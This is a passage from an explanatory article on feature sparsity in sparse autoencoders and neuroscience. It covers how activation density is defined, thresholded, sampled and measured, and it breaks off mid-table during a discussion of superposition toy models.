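# Feature sparsity: how often a feature is near zero, and what that says about it

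## Features, activations and three meanings of sparsity

In neural network research, the sparsity of a feature is the fraction of inputs on which it is inactive. A feature here is one unit of a network's internal activity. Most features that researchers describe this way come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of simpler parts. A typical feature is zero on almost all inputs. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network do, routinely report how often each feature is active, and they often treat that frequency as a clue to what the feature detects. A feature active on one input in a hundred thousand seems to detect something narrow, while one active on a third of all inputs seems to detect something general.

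The number is easy to misread, partly because the same researchers use the word "sparsity" for at least three different quantities.

### Tokens, activation vectors and neurons

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token then passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a list of numbers for that token, called its activation vector. The vector depends on the preceding text as well as the token, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences. According to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments. It has 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B, according to SAELens, an open-source library for training sparse autoencoders. Related vision models work on patches of an image. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective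 remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies one that divides each image into a 14-by-14 grid and holds a 768-number vector for every patch, plus one for the whole image.

In some layers, the individual numbers are natural things to study because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. These numbers are called neurons. Some neurons track one recognisable property of the input, but many respond to several and are called "polysemantic". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

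The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. The overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in others, but this interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

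A direction here is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector, and a feature stored as a direction need not show up in any single neuron. Bricken and colleagues found a direction that tracks Arabic script. They also searched the same layer for a neuron that tracks it, checking the twenty texts that activated each neuron most, and found one neuron with a single Arabic example among its twenty. The direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

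Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common properties, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one property, three tokens remain equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two properties, two tokens remain equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. So a neuron can be near zero most of the time and still respond to unrelated properties.

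### The sparse autoencoder

If the useful units are directions and there are more of them than neurons, we need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to split activation vectors into parts and reconstruct them. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The autoencoder receives only the sum for each token, so it has to learn the directions from a very large number of these sums.

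It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $f(x)$, one number per feature:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ is a template for one feature. Multiplying the row by the vector gives a score for how well the vector matches the template, and the bias $b_e$ shifts that score up or down. ReLU keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. A feature that does not match is therefore exactly zero, so it makes sense to count inactive features.

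The decoder rebuilds the vector from the activations:

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a sum of directions, each weighted by its feature's activation. There are usually many more features than entries in the vector being reconstructed. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, though their largest had 131,072. Lim and colleagues used 49,152 features for a vector of 768 numbers.

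That expansion creates a difficulty. With 4,096 unknown activations and only 512 numbers to match, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same vector, and most of them use a little of everything. Training therefore has to favour solutions that use few features, and the usual way to write this is a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

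The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature activations, which equals their L1 norm because none of them is negative. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training gives up to make that sum smaller. In this setup, each direction has a fixed length of one. Otherwise, training could reduce the sum without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

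The L1 penalty is the classic choice, and people still use it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains 8,192 features on image patches with an L1 coefficient of 0.01. Newer designs use a different penalty, or drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

Researchers use the word "feature" differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the autoencoder's units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the human-interpretable property that a latent may or may not capture. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" more loosely. Below, "feature" always means the measured unit, and "concept" means the property a person would name. A feature's label, such as "Arabic script", is someone's hypothesis about the feature.

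### One table, read in two directions

The activations from running an autoencoder over a body of text can be recorded in a table with one row per input and one column per feature. The small example below uses invented numbers for six tokens and four features. Its right-hand columns and bottom row are totals.

| Input | Arabic script | Country name | Noun | Unlabelled | Features active | Sum of activations |
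|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canada" | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "river" | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| "France" | 0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 6.5 |
| a comma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| an Arabic letter | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Share of inputs active | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 | | |

Each column shows how often one feature is active. The Arabic-script feature is active on one input in six, so its density is about 17% and its feature sparsity is about 83%. The unlabelled feature has a density of about 83% and a feature sparsity of about 17%. Real columns have a much higher proportion of zeros. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data of Bricken and colleagues, so a column for it would have hundreds of zeros for each non-zero entry.

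Each row shows how many features it takes to describe one input. "Canada" takes three and the comma takes one. This count is called L0, and researchers usually report its average, which is 11/6, or about 1.8, for the six rows. Real rows are sparse too. An example configuration in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* keeps 100 of 16,384 features (0.6%) active per row.

The distinction is older than work on language models. *Sparse Filtering* (Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, 2011) describes the same kind of table with rows and columns exchanged, and takes its terms from neuroscience. "Lifetime sparsity" means that each feature is active on few examples, and "population sparsity" means that each example activates few features. The paper points out that either can occur without the other. In the 16,384-feature configuration, for instance, every row is sparse by construction, but the same feature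 could be among the hundred chosen for every example, leaving no zeros in its column.

The last column of the table gives a third quantity, the sum of the activations, which is what an L1 penalty acts on. The sum measures total strength and is a poor guide to the count beside it. "Canada" and "France" have the same sum, 6.5, but "Canada" activates three features and "France" activates two. "River" also activates two features, yet "France" incurs nearly twice the penalty. Penalizing the sum does tend to push small activations to zero, which lowers the count.

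The penalty coefficient is no better as a measure of sparsity, because its size depends on how the penalty is calculated. Lim and colleagues sum the activations for each token, while *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* averages them over the features. With 8,192 features, the sum is 8,192 times the average, so the same coefficient gives a much larger penalty when the activations are summed.

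### The naming problem

All three quantities are called "sparsity", sometimes within one document. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses one symbol for sparsity, defined as the L1 norm during training and as L0 when choosing between trained models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure an autoencoder's sparsity by its L0. The training report *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* puts L0, L1 and histograms of feature density under the heading "Measuring Sparsity".

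Readers can usually tell from context which of these meanings is intended. It is harder to notice that a high sparsity can mean a feature is rarely active in one paper and often active in another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues define a feature's sparsity as the probability $S$ that it is zero. Lim and colleagues list a statistic named "Sparsity (activated frequency)" and compute it as the number of images that activate a feature divided by the number of images seen. A feature with "a sparsity of 0.01" is therefore active on 99% of inputs under the first definition and on 1% under the second.

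Because densities range over many powers of ten, researchers commonly plot their base-ten logarithm, as Lim and colleagues do. A density of 1% becomes −2 and a density of 0.01% becomes −4, so the larger number still belongs to the more active feature. If the axis is labeled "sparsity", a reader can easily assume the opposite. The same ambiguity occurs in software. SAELens has a function that loads an autoencoder together with its "sparsity", and the name doesn't make clear whether higher values mean more active or less active features.

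Neuroscientists used these terms first, and their measures of sparsity also run in opposite directions. One standard measure, named after Treves and Rolls, divides the square of a cell's mean response by the mean of its squared responses. In the form that Ngiam and colleagues give, it equals 1 when all the responses are the same size and falls towards 0 as they concentrate on a few inputs. For the columns of the table above, it is 0.17 for the Arabic-script feature and 0.75 for the unlabelled one. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* uses a version of "lifetime sparseness" that runs the opposite way, from 0 for a cell that all odours activate equally to 1 for a highly selective cell. On that scale the same two columns score 1 and 0.3. Both versions also depend on how strong the responses are, unlike a simple count of zeros. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation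 between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* uses such a count, and calls the frequency with which a unit did not respond "non-firing sparseness".

*Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) notes that lifetime sparsity is often called "selectivity". The name implies more than the measurement shows, because in ordinary English a selective detector responds to a particular kind of thing. High lifetime sparsity shows only that a feature is seldom active, and the few inputs that do activate it may have nothing in common.

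"Density" is the safer word because a higher density always means a feature is active more often. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each of many features, reports "Activations Density" as a percentage. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) takes its figures for Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders from that site and calls a feature dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens. When a source gives only a column of numbers headed "sparsity", the range of the numbers usually shows which measure it uses. Most features in a working autoencoder are inactive on nearly every input, so values clustered just below 1 are inactive fractions and values clustered just above 0 are densities. Negative values are logarithms of densities.

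From here on, "feature sparsity" means the fraction of inputs on which a feature is inactive, and "density" or "activation frequency" means one minus that fraction. "L0" means the number of features active on one input, and "sparsity constraint" means the penalty or rule that limits activity during training. Figures from sources that use these words differently have been converted to these definitions.

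## Computing how often a feature is near zero

Feature sparsity is a proportion, and anyone with a list of a feature's activations can compute it by counting. Write $a_i(x_n)$ for the activation of feature $i$ on the $n$th of $N$ inputs, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest activation that still counts as zero. Feature sparsity $S_i$ and density $D_i$ are then

$$S_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|a_i(x_n)| \le \varepsilon\,\big], \qquad D_i(\varepsilon) = 1 - S_i(\varepsilon)$$

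The bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The absolute value is needed for neurons that can take negative values, because without it an activation of −3 would count as near zero. It makes no difference for ordinary autoencoder features, which are never negative.

The threshold ε can change a feature's density a lot. In the six-token table above, the unlabelled feature has four activations of 0.5, one of 1.0 and one of 0. Its density is 5/6 if ε is zero and 1/6 if ε is 0.5. The country-name feature has activations of 4.0 and 5.0 and is otherwise zero, so its density is 2/6 for both thresholds.

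### Choosing the threshold

For sparse autoencoders, the usual threshold is exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues, for example, define a feature's density as the fraction of tokens on which its value is nonzero. This works because the activation functions in these networks output exact zeros. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. JumpReLU does too, and it also sets positive scores to zero unless they exceed a positive cutoff θ. TopK keeps the K largest scores for each input and sets the others to zero.

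A zero threshold can be more misleading for some of these functions than for others. A ReLU feature with an activation of 0.0001 counts as active even though it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction. JumpReLU prevents this because it never produces activations between zero and θ, so every ε in that range gives the same density.

With TopK, a feature's density depends partly on the other features' scores. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 autoencoders with TopK on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. It then replaced TopK with a JumpReLU cutoff, which keeps the same number of features active on average but not on every token. Suppose K is 50 and a feature has a score of 2 on a token where fifty other features score higher. TopK sets the feature to zero, while a cutoff of 1.5 leaves it active. On another token, the highest fifty scores might include a 0.3, which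 TopK keeps and the cutoff removes. The replacement can therefore raise one feature's density and lower another's while the average L0 stays at 50.

Many neurons in language models are almost never exactly zero. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, so the result is zero only when $z$ is zero. SwiGLU, which the Llama models use, multiplies two numbers for each neuron, and the product is zero only if one of them is zero. If ε is zero, such a neuron has a density of practically 100%, whatever it detects.

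A positive ε gives a more useful number, but the number depends heavily on the choice. Suppose the input to a GELU neuron follows a standard normal distribution:

| Threshold ε | Share of inputs on which the neuron is near zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 63% |

The large jump at the end comes from the shape of the GELU curve. As the input falls below zero, the output dips to about −0.17 and then returns towards zero. Every negative input therefore counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.2, but at 0.1, those with outputs below −0.1 count as active.

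Projections also have no density until someone chooses an ε, because they are nonzero on nearly every token. A projection measures how far an activation vector points along a feature's direction, with no cutoff applied. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* used projections instead of activations to look for features that track a token's position in the text, on the hypothesis that the direction carries this information even where the activation falls short of the JumpReLU cutoff. Projections make sense for measuring that kind of correlation.

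Neuroscientists face this problem routinely, because a neuron's firing rate often has no natural boundary between silence and activity. They have several conventions:

- *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* counts a unit as active if it produces more than 4 spikes.
- Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, set the threshold at one standard deviation for a simulated network and at the 68th percentile of firing rates for recorded neurons.
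- *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports sparseness at half of the maximal response.

Each convention has side effects. A neuron that fires a lot in general exceeds a fixed number of spikes more easily. A percentile works for counting how many neurons are active at one moment, but if it is computed from each neuron's own firing rates, every neuron has the same density. Half of the maximum tends to rise with sample size, because the largest response does. Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, report that firing rates often follow a roughly exponential distribution, in which higher rates become steadily less common. For a neuron with an exactly exponential distribution, about 7% of responses exceed half the maximum in a typical sample of 100, but only about 0.07% do in a typical sample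 of a million.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, reviewed fifteen measures from signal processing and regard this dependence on ε as a defect of counting. They also argue that a count of exact zeros is useless for noisy data, since noise turns zeros into small numbers. That objection mostly doesn't apply to autoencoder features, because a rule sets their zeros. For other features, a simple check is to compute the density at several values of ε. If the density barely changes, the choice of ε is not important.

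### Tokens, documents, patches and images

The formula also doesn't specify what one input is. Language-model researchers usually count tokens, but one could instead count documents and call a feature active on a document if it is active on at least one token in it. The two counts can differ enormously, depending on how the activations cluster.

Take documents of 1,024 tokens and three features, each active on one token in 1,024:

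| Where the feature is active | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| On the first word of every document | 0.1% | 100% |
| At random places | 0.1% | 63% |
| On every token of one document in 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

To calculate the middle row, suppose a feature is active on each token independently with probability $p$. It is inactive on all $L$ tokens of a document with probability $(1-p)^L$, so it appears in a share $1-(1-p)^L$ of documents. At a density of 0.3%, that share is 95%. A feature can therefore be active on very few tokens and still appear in most documents.

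Real features fall between these extremes. A feature for a common punctuation pattern would be scattered across documents, while an Arabic-script feature would be concentrated in the few that contain Arabic. The share of tokens shows how much of the model's processing involves the feature, while the share of documents is more relevant to anyone using the feature to flag documents.

Images work the same way. The vision model that Lim and colleagues studied divides each image into 196 patches, so a feature active on exactly one patch of every image has a density of about 0.5% by patch and 100% by image. Lim and colleagues count images, so their densities are not comparable with densities from a study that counts patches.

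In brain recordings, the input is often a slice of time. Berkes and colleagues grouped spikes into 10-millisecond slices for ferrets and 25-millisecond slices for rats. A neuron that fires exactly once every 100 milliseconds is active in 10% of the shorter slices and 25% of the longer ones.

### Which text, and which tokens in it

A feature's density depends on the text it is measured on. If a feature is active on 2% of tokens in computer code and 0.01% of other tokens, its density is about 0.1% on a collection that is 5% code and about 1% on a collection that is half code.

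This matters when researchers measure density on general web text and then apply an autoencoder to conversations. He et al. trained their autoencoders on a mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, then tested them on 4,000 chat histories, using a version of Llama that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. L0 did not rise significantly, except at the model's last layer.

That result is reassuring about the overall amount of activity but gives little information about individual features. The average L0 is the sum of the features' densities, so it can stay the same while features for legal text activate less often and features for greetings activate more often. A density measured on web text may therefore be badly wrong for chat even if L0 is about right.

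Text length also affects how often features are active. He et al. trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, then tested on documents of 8,192 tokens. Average L0 rose from 50 to 55, so features were active about 10% more often on average in the longer documents.

A single paper sometimes uses published densities computed on different texts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses Neuronpedia's densities for Google's autoencoders and, for its own autoencoders, densities computed on 100 million tokens of C4, a collection of web pages. The difference in text probably affects whether a feature counts as active on more than 10% of tokens only if its density is close to 10%. It would matter more when comparing two features with densities of 0.001% and 0.002%.

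A feature's density can depend on whether special tokens are counted. Many language models receive a special token at the start of each document, and He and colleagues exclude both this token and the end-of-text token from training. If a feature is active only on the start token, and documents are 1,024 tokens long, its density is about 0.1% when start tokens are counted. If they are excluded, its density is zero and the feature looks dead.

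Padding can distort the measured density more. When software processes texts of different lengths together, it fills out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. If a text has 100 real tokens and 924 padding tokens, and the calculation includes the padding, a feature active on 10 real tokens and no padding appears to have a density of about 1% instead of 10%. A feature that responds to padding appears to be active on at least 90% of tokens.

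### Sampling error

Even with all these choices fixed, a density is an estimate from a sample. If the tokens are independent and the true density is $p$, the number of activations in $N$ tokens averages $Np$ and has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{Np}$ when $p$ is small. Dividing one by the other gives the relative error:

$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{Np}}{Np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

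So the precision depends on the number of activations, and only indirectly on the number of tokens. A feature with a density of $10^{-5}$ is active about 10 times in a million tokens, which gives a relative error of about 32%. In 100 million tokens it is active about 1,000 times, and the error falls to about 3%. Observing exactly 10 activations in a million tokens gives a 95% confidence interval for the true density of about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, a range of almost a factor of four.

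A set of only a few dozen inputs is too small to measure low densities. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, showed monkeys 68 images, and *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* measures the activity of network units on 79 images. With 79 images, the lowest density above zero is one image in 79, or 1.3%, which would be unusually high for a language model feature.

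If a feature is never active in the sample, the data still give an upper limit. The chance of seeing no activation in $N$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a feature is never active in 10 million tokens, the 95% upper bound on its density is therefore about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. He et al. call a feature inactive if it is not active once in 100,000 tokens, for which the same rule gives a looser upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. A feature with a true density of $10^{-5}$ has a 37% chance of being called inactive under this definition. During training, Bricken et al. counted a feature as dead if it was not active in 12,500 training steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 100 million tokens. A feature with a density of $10^{-5}$ would be active about a thousand times in that many tokens.

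All these figures hold only if tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and often a sentence. He and colleagues note that activations at different positions in one document tend to be highly correlated. Suppose a feature is active in unbroken runs of 50 tokens. A thousand activations then come from only 20 runs, so the relative error is closer to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, than to 3%.

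The upper bound can be wrong by much more. Ten million tokens make up just under 10,000 documents of 1,024 tokens each. A feature that is active on every token of one document in 10,000 has a density of $10^{-4}$, but there is a 38% chance that the sample contains no such document. The formula would then give an upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is more than 300 times too low.

The remedy is to take a few tokens from each of many documents. For their displays of feature activations, Bricken and colleagues took ten tokens from each of about ten million passages, for a total of 100 million tokens. If that is impractical, one can calculate the error from the variation between documents instead of the number of tokens.

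Errors can also be shared between features. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes an autoencoder in which more than half of the features were active on fewer than one input in 10,000. One input activated 95% of these rare features. Including or leaving out such an input changes the counts for about half of the autoencoder's features.

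### Why the axis is logarithmic

The features that Bricken and colleagues found typically have densities between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$. In a histogram with a hundred equal bars from 0 to 1, they would all fall into the first bar. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same width, so a group of features around $10^{-5}$ appears separate from one around $10^{-3}$. A relative sampling error of 32% also has the same width everywhere on this axis.

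Logarithmic histograms can't directly show features with a density of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Software either drops these features or adds a tiny constant, which puts all of them in one bar at the far left. A reader who doesn't know which method was used can't tell how many features were never active.

The left-hand side of the plot is also unreliable. In a sample of a million tokens, features with one, two and three activations appear at about −6, −5.7 and −5.5, with nothing in between. If a thousand features all had a true density of exactly $10^{-6}$, about 370 would show no activations, another 370 would show one, about 180 would show two and the rest more. The histogram would show a spread of densities even though the true densities were identical. He et al. evaluate their autoencoders on 50 million tokens and plot frequencies down to $10^{-7}$, where a feature would have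 about five activations.

Finally, the height of a bar shows how many features have a given density, which is a poor guide to their share of the activity. For example, in a dictionary with 9,900 features at a density of 0.1% and 100 at 20%, the dense features would form a small bump at the right, containing 1% of the total. But on an average token, about 20 of the dense features would be active, compared with about 10 of the others.

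### Measures that take strength into account

A count treats activations of 0.1 and 10 alike. Other measures give more weight to strong activations, and neuroscientists often prefer them because they require no threshold. Three example features, each measured on the same 100 inputs, illustrate the difference. The "steady" feature has an activation of 1 on ten inputs and zero on the rest. The "uneven" feature has an activation of 10 on one input, 0.1 on nine inputs, and zero on the rest. The "frequent" feature has an activation of 1 on 90 inputs and zero on the rest.

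| Measure | Steady | Uneven | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density with ε = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Density with ε = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Treves–Rolls | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.90 |
| Kurtosis (minus 3) | 5.1 | 94.8 | 5.1 |
| Gini index | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The Treves–Rolls measure, in the form that Rolls and Tovee use, is

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n r_n\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n r_n^2}$$

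where $r_n$ is the response to input $n$. For the uneven feature, the activations sum to 10.9, so the mean is 0.109 and its square is about 0.0119. The squares sum to 100.09, so their mean is about 1.001. The ratio is about 0.012, as if the feature were active on little more than one input in a hundred.

The measure equals the density for a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength. If the feature is active on $k$ inputs at strength $c$, the numerator is $(kc/N)^2$ and the denominator is $kc^2/N$, so the ratio is $k/N$. The measure no longer equals the density when responses are graded. For example, a neuron with exponentially distributed firing rates has a value of 0.5 even though it may never be silent.

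The Treves–Rolls measure needs no threshold, but its value depends on which firing rate counts as zero and on the set of images. Rolls and Tovee recorded neurons in the monkey temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces, and found an average value of 0.65 over 68 images. When they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate (its firing rate without a stimulus) and set negative results to zero, the average fell to 0.33. For the face images alone, the same calculation gave 0.60, because these neurons respond to many different faces.

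Rolls and Tovee put more emphasis on the figure computed without subtracting the spontaneous rate, partly because other neurons receive the full firing rate, including the spontaneous part. Another reason is that some neurons fire below their spontaneous rate for certain stimuli, and setting those responses to zero discards them. This problem also affects projections and GELU neurons, but not ReLU features.

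Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It averages the fourth power of each activation's distance from the mean, with distance measured in standard deviations. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* describes its measure as the fourth standardised moment, which implies no subtraction, so the two papers' values may not be directly comparable.

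Because of the fourth power, a single extreme activation can dominate the result, as it does for the uneven feature. A worse flaw for measuring how often a feature is active is that a high kurtosis can mean the feature is either rarely active or rarely inactive. Kurtosis depends on distances from the mean, so a feature that is on for 10% of inputs has the same kurtosis as one that is off for 10%. The steady and frequent features, for example, both have a kurtosis of 5.1.

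The Gini index is best known as a measure of inequality in wealth. Sort the activations from smallest to largest, so that $r_{(1)}$ is the smallest. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{r_{(k)}}{\sum_n r_n}\left(\frac{N - k + \frac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

This measure is zero if all activations are equal and approaches 1 if a single input has all the activation. For an on-off feature it equals the feature sparsity, so the steady feature scores 0.90. The uneven feature scores 0.98 because one input accounts for 92% of its total activation.

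Hurley and Rickard compared the fifteen measures against six criteria, several of them from the economics of inequality:

- *Robin Hood*: moving some activation from a large value to a smaller one lowers sparsity.
- *Scaling*: multiplying all values by a constant leaves it unchanged.
- *Rising Tide*: adding a constant to all values lowers it.
- *Cloning*: duplicating the whole list leaves it unchanged.
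- *Bill Gates*: making one value larger and larger raises it.
- *Babies*: adding zeros raises it.

Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. Counting zeros meets Scaling and Babies. Counting values up to a positive ε meets only Babies. It fails Scaling because doubling every value can push some over the threshold. These results are for the raw number of zeros. Feature sparsity also meets Cloning because it divides that number by $N$, so duplicating the list doesn't change it.

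The fifteen measures do not include Treves–Rolls, but one minus the Treves–Rolls value also meets all six criteria. The Treves–Rolls value equals $a = 1/(1 + \sigma^2/\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the mean response and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Moving activation from a large value to a small one lowers $\sigma$ without changing $\mu$, and adding a positive constant raises only $\mu$, so both reduce $1 - a$. Multiplying by a positive constant changes $\sigma$ and $\mu$ in proportion, and duplicating the list changes neither, so both leave $1 - a$ unchanged. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure meeting these four criteria meets the other two.

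Meeting more criteria does not make a measure better for every purpose. Robin Hood, for instance, requires a measure to depend on activation strength, which a count excludes by design. For autoencoder features, density has the advantage of being a probability, so multiplying it by a number of tokens gives the expected number of activations, and adding up the densities of all features gives the average L0. The Gini index and the Treves–Rolls measure are useful alongside density. If a feature's Treves–Rolls value is far below its density, most of its activations are weak compared with a few strong ones. Weak activations can match the feature's label less well, as they do for the Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues, so the density of such a feature may mostly reflect inputs to which its label does not apply.

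### Lifetime and population sparseness

So far we have applied these formulas to the columns of the activation table, which gives lifetime sparseness. Applying them to the rows gives population sparseness. Berkes and colleagues link the two measures to different benefits. Lifetime sparseness relates to how selective a cell is and how much energy the code uses, while population sparseness relates to whether different stimuli activate small, distinct groups of cells.

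If one simply counts zeros, the average across features equals the average across tokens. Both equal the share of zeros in the whole table, because adding up the rows first gives the same total as adding up the columns first. In the six-token example, 11 of the 24 entries are nonzero, so the average density of the four features and the average share of features active on a token are both 11/24. Very different patterns can produce the same averages.

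This is not true of measures that take strength into account. Berkes and colleagues note that the average lifetime and population values are identical if the units are statistically independent, but that in practice the units are not. If there are ten features, all active at strength 1 on the same ten of 100 inputs and zero on the rest, each has a lifetime Treves–Rolls value of 0.10. On those ten inputs, every feature is equally active, so the population value is 1, the least sparse possible. On the other 90, the population formula divides zero by zero. Berkes and colleagues had to discard moments with no neural activity for this reason.

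For a long time, neuroscientists mostly recorded only a few cells at once, so they inferred population sparseness from lifetime sparseness. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* measured population sparseness directly, by imaging a large number of neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys. Population sparseness was similar to the lifetime sparseness of the same neurons. With half of the maximal response as the threshold, only 0.5% of the neurons were active, which is considerably sparser than expected from earlier single-cell recordings in macaques.

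Lifetime sparseness can also change when the inputs stay the same. Berkes and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of three rats while the animals watched a two-minute film, both awake and under four levels of anaesthesia. Lifetime and population sparseness both increased with the concentration of the anaesthetic. Overall firing decreased, but earlier experiments had found that neurons under anaesthesia remain about as selective for the orientation and direction of motion of what the animal sees. Together, these results suggest that a neuron can become sparser because it responds less overall, without a change in the kind of input it responds to most.

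## Why useful features are expected to be rarely active

Interpretability researchers generally expect a useful feature to be inactive on most inputs. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Most of the concepts a model tracks are absent from any given input.
2. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so a network can store more of them than it has dimensions.
3. A method that recovers these concepts will therefore produce rarely active features.
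4. A rarely active feature is therefore likely to correspond to a real concept.

From steps 1 to 3, we can predict how often good features will be active. Step 4 treats rare activation as evidence that a feature is good. This step does not follow from the other three, and most of the evidence against the argument is about it.

### Most concepts are absent from most inputs

Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and that few tokens refer to Martin Luther King or occur in a passage about music. More specific concepts are also generally more numerous, and each one is rarer. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 concepts of the form "this token is X", and each is present on one input in 50,000 on average.

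The argument only needs most concepts to be rare. Some properties, such as position in the text, matter on every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* cites earlier work that found directions for position, as well as "entropy directions" that are always active. A layer can use a few dimensions for properties that are always relevant and pack rare concepts into the others.

Any yes-or-no concept can be stated in a form that is present on at most half of all inputs. For example, "not in Arabic script" is true of nearly every token, but "in Arabic script" carries the same information and is rarely true. A constant term can represent the usual case, so the feature only has to mark the exceptions. This doesn't work for position, which has no usual value.

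Whether useful concepts are rare also depends on the data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language, where a concept like "serendipitous" seldom comes up, with chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### Rare concepts can share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data to find out whether a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions. In the simplest case, the input is a list of five numbers, which they call features ("input features" below). Each stands for a concept and has the same probability $S$, called its sparsity, of being zero. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1.

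The network compresses the five numbers $x$ into two numbers $h$ and then tries to restore the original five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one input feature in the two-dimensional space. To read an input feature back, the network multiplies its direction by $h$, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

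$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ determines how much an error on input feature $i$ counts, and it differs across the five features. What the trained network stores depends on $S$. The right-hand column gives the probability that two or more input features are active at once, assuming they are independent.

| Sparsity $S$ | What the network stores | Chance of a collision |
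|---|---|---|
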